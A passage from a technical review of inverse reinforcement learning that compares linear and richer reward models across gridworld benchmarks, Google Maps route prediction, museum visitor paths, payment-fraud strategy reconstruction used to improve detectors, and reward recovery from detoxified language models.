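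In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. On Objectworld the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well. They then built a harder test, Binaryworld, in which every square is red or blue. A square's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network learned this rule, while the linear method did poorly and the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations.

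A linear reward over nine colour indicators cannot express "exactly four blue squares", but two features that count the blue squares would be enough. These tests confirm that a linear reward fails when the designer leaves out an important combination of features. The experimenters chose rewards that depend on such combinations, so the results don't measure how often this failure happens in practice.

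### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues tested the question on real routes at a much larger scale, with a road network of 200 million states. They compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole recorded route. The last four rows below all use the maximum-entropy model:

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers | Average negative log-probability, cars |
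|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% | – |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | – |
| Linear | 45.2% | 49.1% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 49.6% | 3.73 |
| One weight per edge | 49.2% | 54.0% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus one weight per edge | 50.1% | 54.9% | 2.89 |

An edge is a permitted move from one road segment to the next. A reward with one weight per edge is still linear, because each edge has its own indicator feature. For cars, these weights raised accuracy by 4.0 points over the ordinary linear reward, while the neural network raised it by only 0.2. Most of the gain therefore came from adding features. However, the network had only two hidden layers of 18 units, and a larger one might have done better.

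The results differ when the models are compared by the probability they give to recorded car trips. The network made these trips about twice as likely as the linear reward did, although it rarely changed which route came first. The per-edge reward ranked the right route first more often than the ordinary linear reward did, but it made the recorded trips billions of times less likely on geometric average, possibly because its weights were too large. That would make the model overconfident without changing how it ranks the routes.

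Some of the per-edge weights correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the fit compensated by giving the gated stretch a large positive weight. That weight is useful for recommending routes in Nottingham, but it is not evidence that drivers there prefer gated roads.

Maximum entropy's advantage in the Pittsburgh taxi study did not reappear in a larger study of car routes. With linear rewards, the turn-by-turn model predicted 45.24% of routes exactly and the maximum-entropy model 45.21%. Maximum margin predicted 42.4%, slightly below the hand-tuned penalties. The turn-by-turn model also assigned a higher probability to the recorded trips than the maximum-entropy model did. The Pittsburgh study counted partial matches and had far fewer trips, so the results don't strictly conflict,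 but they give little reason to expect maximum entropy to predict routes better in general.

Barnes and colleagues scaled up a hybrid of the two models to the whole world. The hybrid allows for all routes for a limited number of steps, then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. With a limit of ten steps, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but the evidence is weak, because with the richest reward the hybrid's lead was only 0.23 points for cars (p = 0.051). Worldwide, the hybrid raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%.

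The loss also spiked during maximum-entropy fitting when rewards came close to zero. Barnes and colleagues traced the spikes to loops, which can make Z(θ), and therefore the loss, infinite. This happens if the matrix of exp(reward) for every permitted move, excluding the destination, has a largest eigenvalue above 1. For the driver who can circle either of two blocks, the eigenvalue is 2e^−0.5 ≈ 1.21. They also proved that with a linear reward, the weights that keep the loss finite form a convex set. They kept the fit inside this set by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully.

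### Visitors in a museum

In October 2026, Rusu and colleagues compared linear rewards with rewards based on distance in curved space. On Objectworld, their hyperbolic rewards outperformed both the linear reward and a neural network, whether the learner followed an optimal policy or a stochastic one.

The next experiment used 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, with 18 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The 15 features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. One of the hyperbolic rewards predicted the visitors' positions best, using 15 parameters compared with the neural network's 1,601.

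Four test walks are too few to rank several models with any confidence. All the models also use rewards that depend only on where the visitor stands. This is unrealistic for a museum visit, because walking back to an exhibit earns the same reward as seeing it for the first time.

Rusu and colleagues also measured how strongly each fitted reward links pairs of exhibits, meaning how much the effect of being near one depends on the distance to the other. In the hyperbolic rewards, these links correlated with which exhibits the same visitors approached, which is evidence that combinations of exhibits matter to visitors. The linear reward could not show this correlation, because a weighted sum of distances contains no links between exhibits. A designer could add products of distances to the linear model to represent such links, but the study did not try this.

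### Payment fraud

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), He, Han and colleagues do add such products. They inferred a linear reward from fraudsters' payment sequences at Ant International, a payment company. Some features combine an action with the response to the previous payment. For example, one equals 1 if the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device immediately after a rejection.

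A neural-network policy, trained on the learned reward plus an entropy bonus, then generated new fraud sequences, which He and colleagues added to the training data of fraud detectors. The table gives the effect on the company's main detector, in percentage points:

| Added training data | Change in ranking accuracy (AUC) | Change in share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.39 | +1.62 |
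| Same method without the products | −0.26 | +0.65 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.14 | −0.36 |
| Repeated real fraud cases | −0.05 | +1.09 |

AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one. The last column counts fraud among the 2% of payments that the detector ranks as riskiest. The full method improved nine of the twelve results across four detectors and three measures. In a 30-day trial on live payments, it helped catch 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of US$9,738.

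The second row again shows how much a linear reward depends on its features. The cloning comparison is useful because the cloned policy used the same network and the same candidate payments. Otherwise this study applies the method without testing it. A better detector doesn't show that the weights describe what fraudsters want, since somewhat wrong weights could still generate useful examples. The weights did lead analysts to a pattern of rapid retries with several cards, which appeared in 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones.

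### Language models

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) fitted linear rewards to language models that had learned to avoid toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they could compare the fitted reward with the true one. The features were a pretrained model's numerical representation of each output.

For each prompt, Patel and colleagues paired an output from the trained model with one from the original model. One of their two losses, which they call maximum-entropy, is

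−log [1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))],

where Δ is the reward of the trained model's output minus that of the other, and τ is a temperature. This is the soft-optimal model of a choice between two options, although neither language model ever made that choice.

The fit can still recover the training reward, but only if the training came close to its optimum and the classifier's score is roughly linear in the features. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, the loss is lowest when the reward equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, plus a constant for each prompt. The training balanced the classifier's score against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so at its optimum the same logarithm equals the score divided by the strength of the penalty, plus a constant.

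Patel and colleagues propose giving extra weight to pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. They add a second linear term for these pairs, so the reward stays linear and only its fitted weights change. They report that the resulting reward is closer to the true reward than the one from the standard fit. Retraining a model on it reduced toxicity nearly as much as retraining on the true reward.

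They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of compatible rewards. A smaller set helps only if it still contains the true reward. Each constraint requires the trained model's output to score higher than the original model's, but the original model will sometimes produce the less toxic output, and the true reward then violates the constraint.

The study tests reward recovery more directly than the taxi or Google Maps experiments could. But it treats each output as a single action, so it doesn't test how the method handles planning or chance.
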